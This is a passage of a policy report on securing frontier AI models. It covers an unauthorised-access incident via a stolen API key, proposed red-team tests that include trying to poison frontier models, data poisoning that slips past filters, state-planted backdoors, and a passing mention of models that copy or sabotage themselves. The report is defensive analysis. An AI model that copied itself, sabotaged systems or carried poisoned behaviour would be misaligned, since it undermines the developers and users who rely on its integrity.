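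Nevo has proposed a much tougher test, in which US intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insider credentials. Banerjee and Aarne also want intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, and private security firms to try to poison frontier models. We would learn more from such tests than from any questionnaire, since commercial testers can't imitate the most capable states.

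### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. The group reportedly had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Fortune, 2026).

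The August risk report probably describes the same incident, though it doesn't mention the Bloomberg story. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of an outside tip.

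The intruders used a stolen key to send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer does, but they never took the weights. They lost access when Anthropic closed the route, whereas a thief with the weights file would still have the model. The key did give them part of what a weight thief wants, because the model was running without its biological filters on that route. Bandwidth limits and two-person approval for weights wouldn't have helped, since the intruders used the model without copying it. Anthropic had carefully limited who could use the model, but the weak point was a supplier of training data.

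### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify how good the security has to be, so a developer that honestly describes modest protection can comply.

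Its incident-reporting rule counts theft of weights, or tampering with them, as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft that had injured nobody might not have to report it under that heading. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legislation that would count any theft or malicious modification of a covered model's weights. This seems clearly better, because officials would want to hear about a theft before anybody gets hurt.

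In the European Union, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirement. Each signatory states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside attackers.

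| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Covers unreleased weights | Covers weights until the developer publishes or deletes them |
| Tampering | Covers unreleased weights | Mentions sabotage, but most of the detail concerns theft and access |
| Insiders | Included, with no specific measures | Background checks and training; also covers models that copy or sabotage themselves |
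| Fine-tuning data | Not named | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
| System prompts | Not named | No specific security measure |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires developers to publish a safety framework. At the federal level, NIST began work in 2025 on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. The catalogue covers integrity at length, so the overlays could fill some of the gaps in the table. But they are guidance, and bind a private company only if a contract or regulation adopts them.

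SB 53 and the EU code apply to the model's developer, so they don't cover the adapter the bank trained, the conversation records it uses as training data, or its system prompt. Privacy and banking law may protect customers' details in those records, but rules against leaking the records don't require anyone to check them for poisoned data.

### Does secrecy get more attention than integrity?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent to RAND's framework for confidentiality, which maps the threats and sets levels of defence. They think the market takes care of availability, because outages cost companies money.

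They are right about RAND, whose 2024 report deals only with the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It leaves out integrity and data poisoning, partly because developers often scrape or buy their training data and so have less control over it. Having less control is a reason to worry more about poisoning, though RAND was only choosing what to study. When RAND extended the scale in 2026, it added another kind of secret, but the new list includes data poisoning only as a way to make a model leak its developer's methods.

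However, measures that keep these assets secret often protect their integrity too. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes them harder to change as well as to copy. RAND's SL3 includes frequent comparisons of systems against a known good configuration, and its SL4 requires build records for all software. A developer that reached SL4 to keep its weights secret would also protect their integrity much better than most developers do now. It would still have no defence against poisoned training data from a supplier, because none of the measures on RAND's list check what a model learns from its data.

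This criticism applies less to the newer documents. SB 53 covers modification of model weights as well as their transfer. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations repeatedly mention modified weights along with stolen ones, and for models that automate research, they call for controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's roadmap covers theft, sabotage and manipulation. But these documents mostly name integrity as a goal and give far less detail on how to achieve it than RAND gives for secrecy.

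Anthropic's experience with fine-tuning data shows one reason for this. It checked a representative sample of its later training data and reward signals against its published principles for Claude. The checks found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running them routinely, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. These results are reassuring about obvious problems, but they are much weaker evidence about poison that looks like ordinary text, which filters missed almost entirely in the Phantom Transfer experiments. It is much harder to tell whether a data check missed something than to confirm that a developer has installed a bandwidth limit.

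System prompts get the least attention. RAND's scale, SB 53 and Anthropic's roadmap include no specific protection for them, although the Grok incidents came from unauthorised or accidental prompt changes.

### Cost and competition

Developers have a reasonable case against adopting the highest security level. RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. By the time of the 2026 report, the disagreement had narrowed. Experts on both sides mostly accepted that know-how needed strong protection and that this would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense for a particular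 company.

That depends on whose benefit counts. Suppose, hypothetically, that better security costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The developer's expected gain is

0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million,

so it won't spend the money. The expected gain to society is

0.1 × $22 billion = $2.2 billion,

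more than twice the cost. Nevo gives a real version of the problem. If a foreign state plants backdoors in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. He also argues that a company which spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional commitment because a careful developer that paused while others continued would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its own ability to do safety research at the frontier.

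This argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody will act first. It also applies better to pausing than to security, because a company that races ahead with weights a rival can steal is partly helping that rival. The obvious solution is a rule that binds all the leading developers at once, which Anthropic says it wants. Nevo suggests a more modest first step: the government could help develop the hardware, buildings and vetting for SL5 in advance.

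### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights, and sometimes weights leak. RAND cites the 2023 leak of Meta's language model and, arguably, another from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. RAND says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

This also weakens the case for guarding other models of similar ability. According to the ai.rud.is post, GLM 5.3, which anyone can get, is as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, a thief would gain little from stealing Mythos 5. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download.

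RAND's statement is true of secrecy but not of integrity, since anyone who downloads a public model still depends on an unaltered file and clean training data. The law mostly does not address this risk. SB 53's rule on weights covers only unreleased weights, and the EU code's security measures end when the developer publishes the weights. A developer could therefore be required to prevent tampering until release, but neither text would require it to sign the files so that users can detect tampering afterwards.

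Publishing weights also makes problems introduced before release harder to fix. A developer that finds a backdoor in a model it serves from its own machines can replace the weights the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people, and some of them will keep running the old file.
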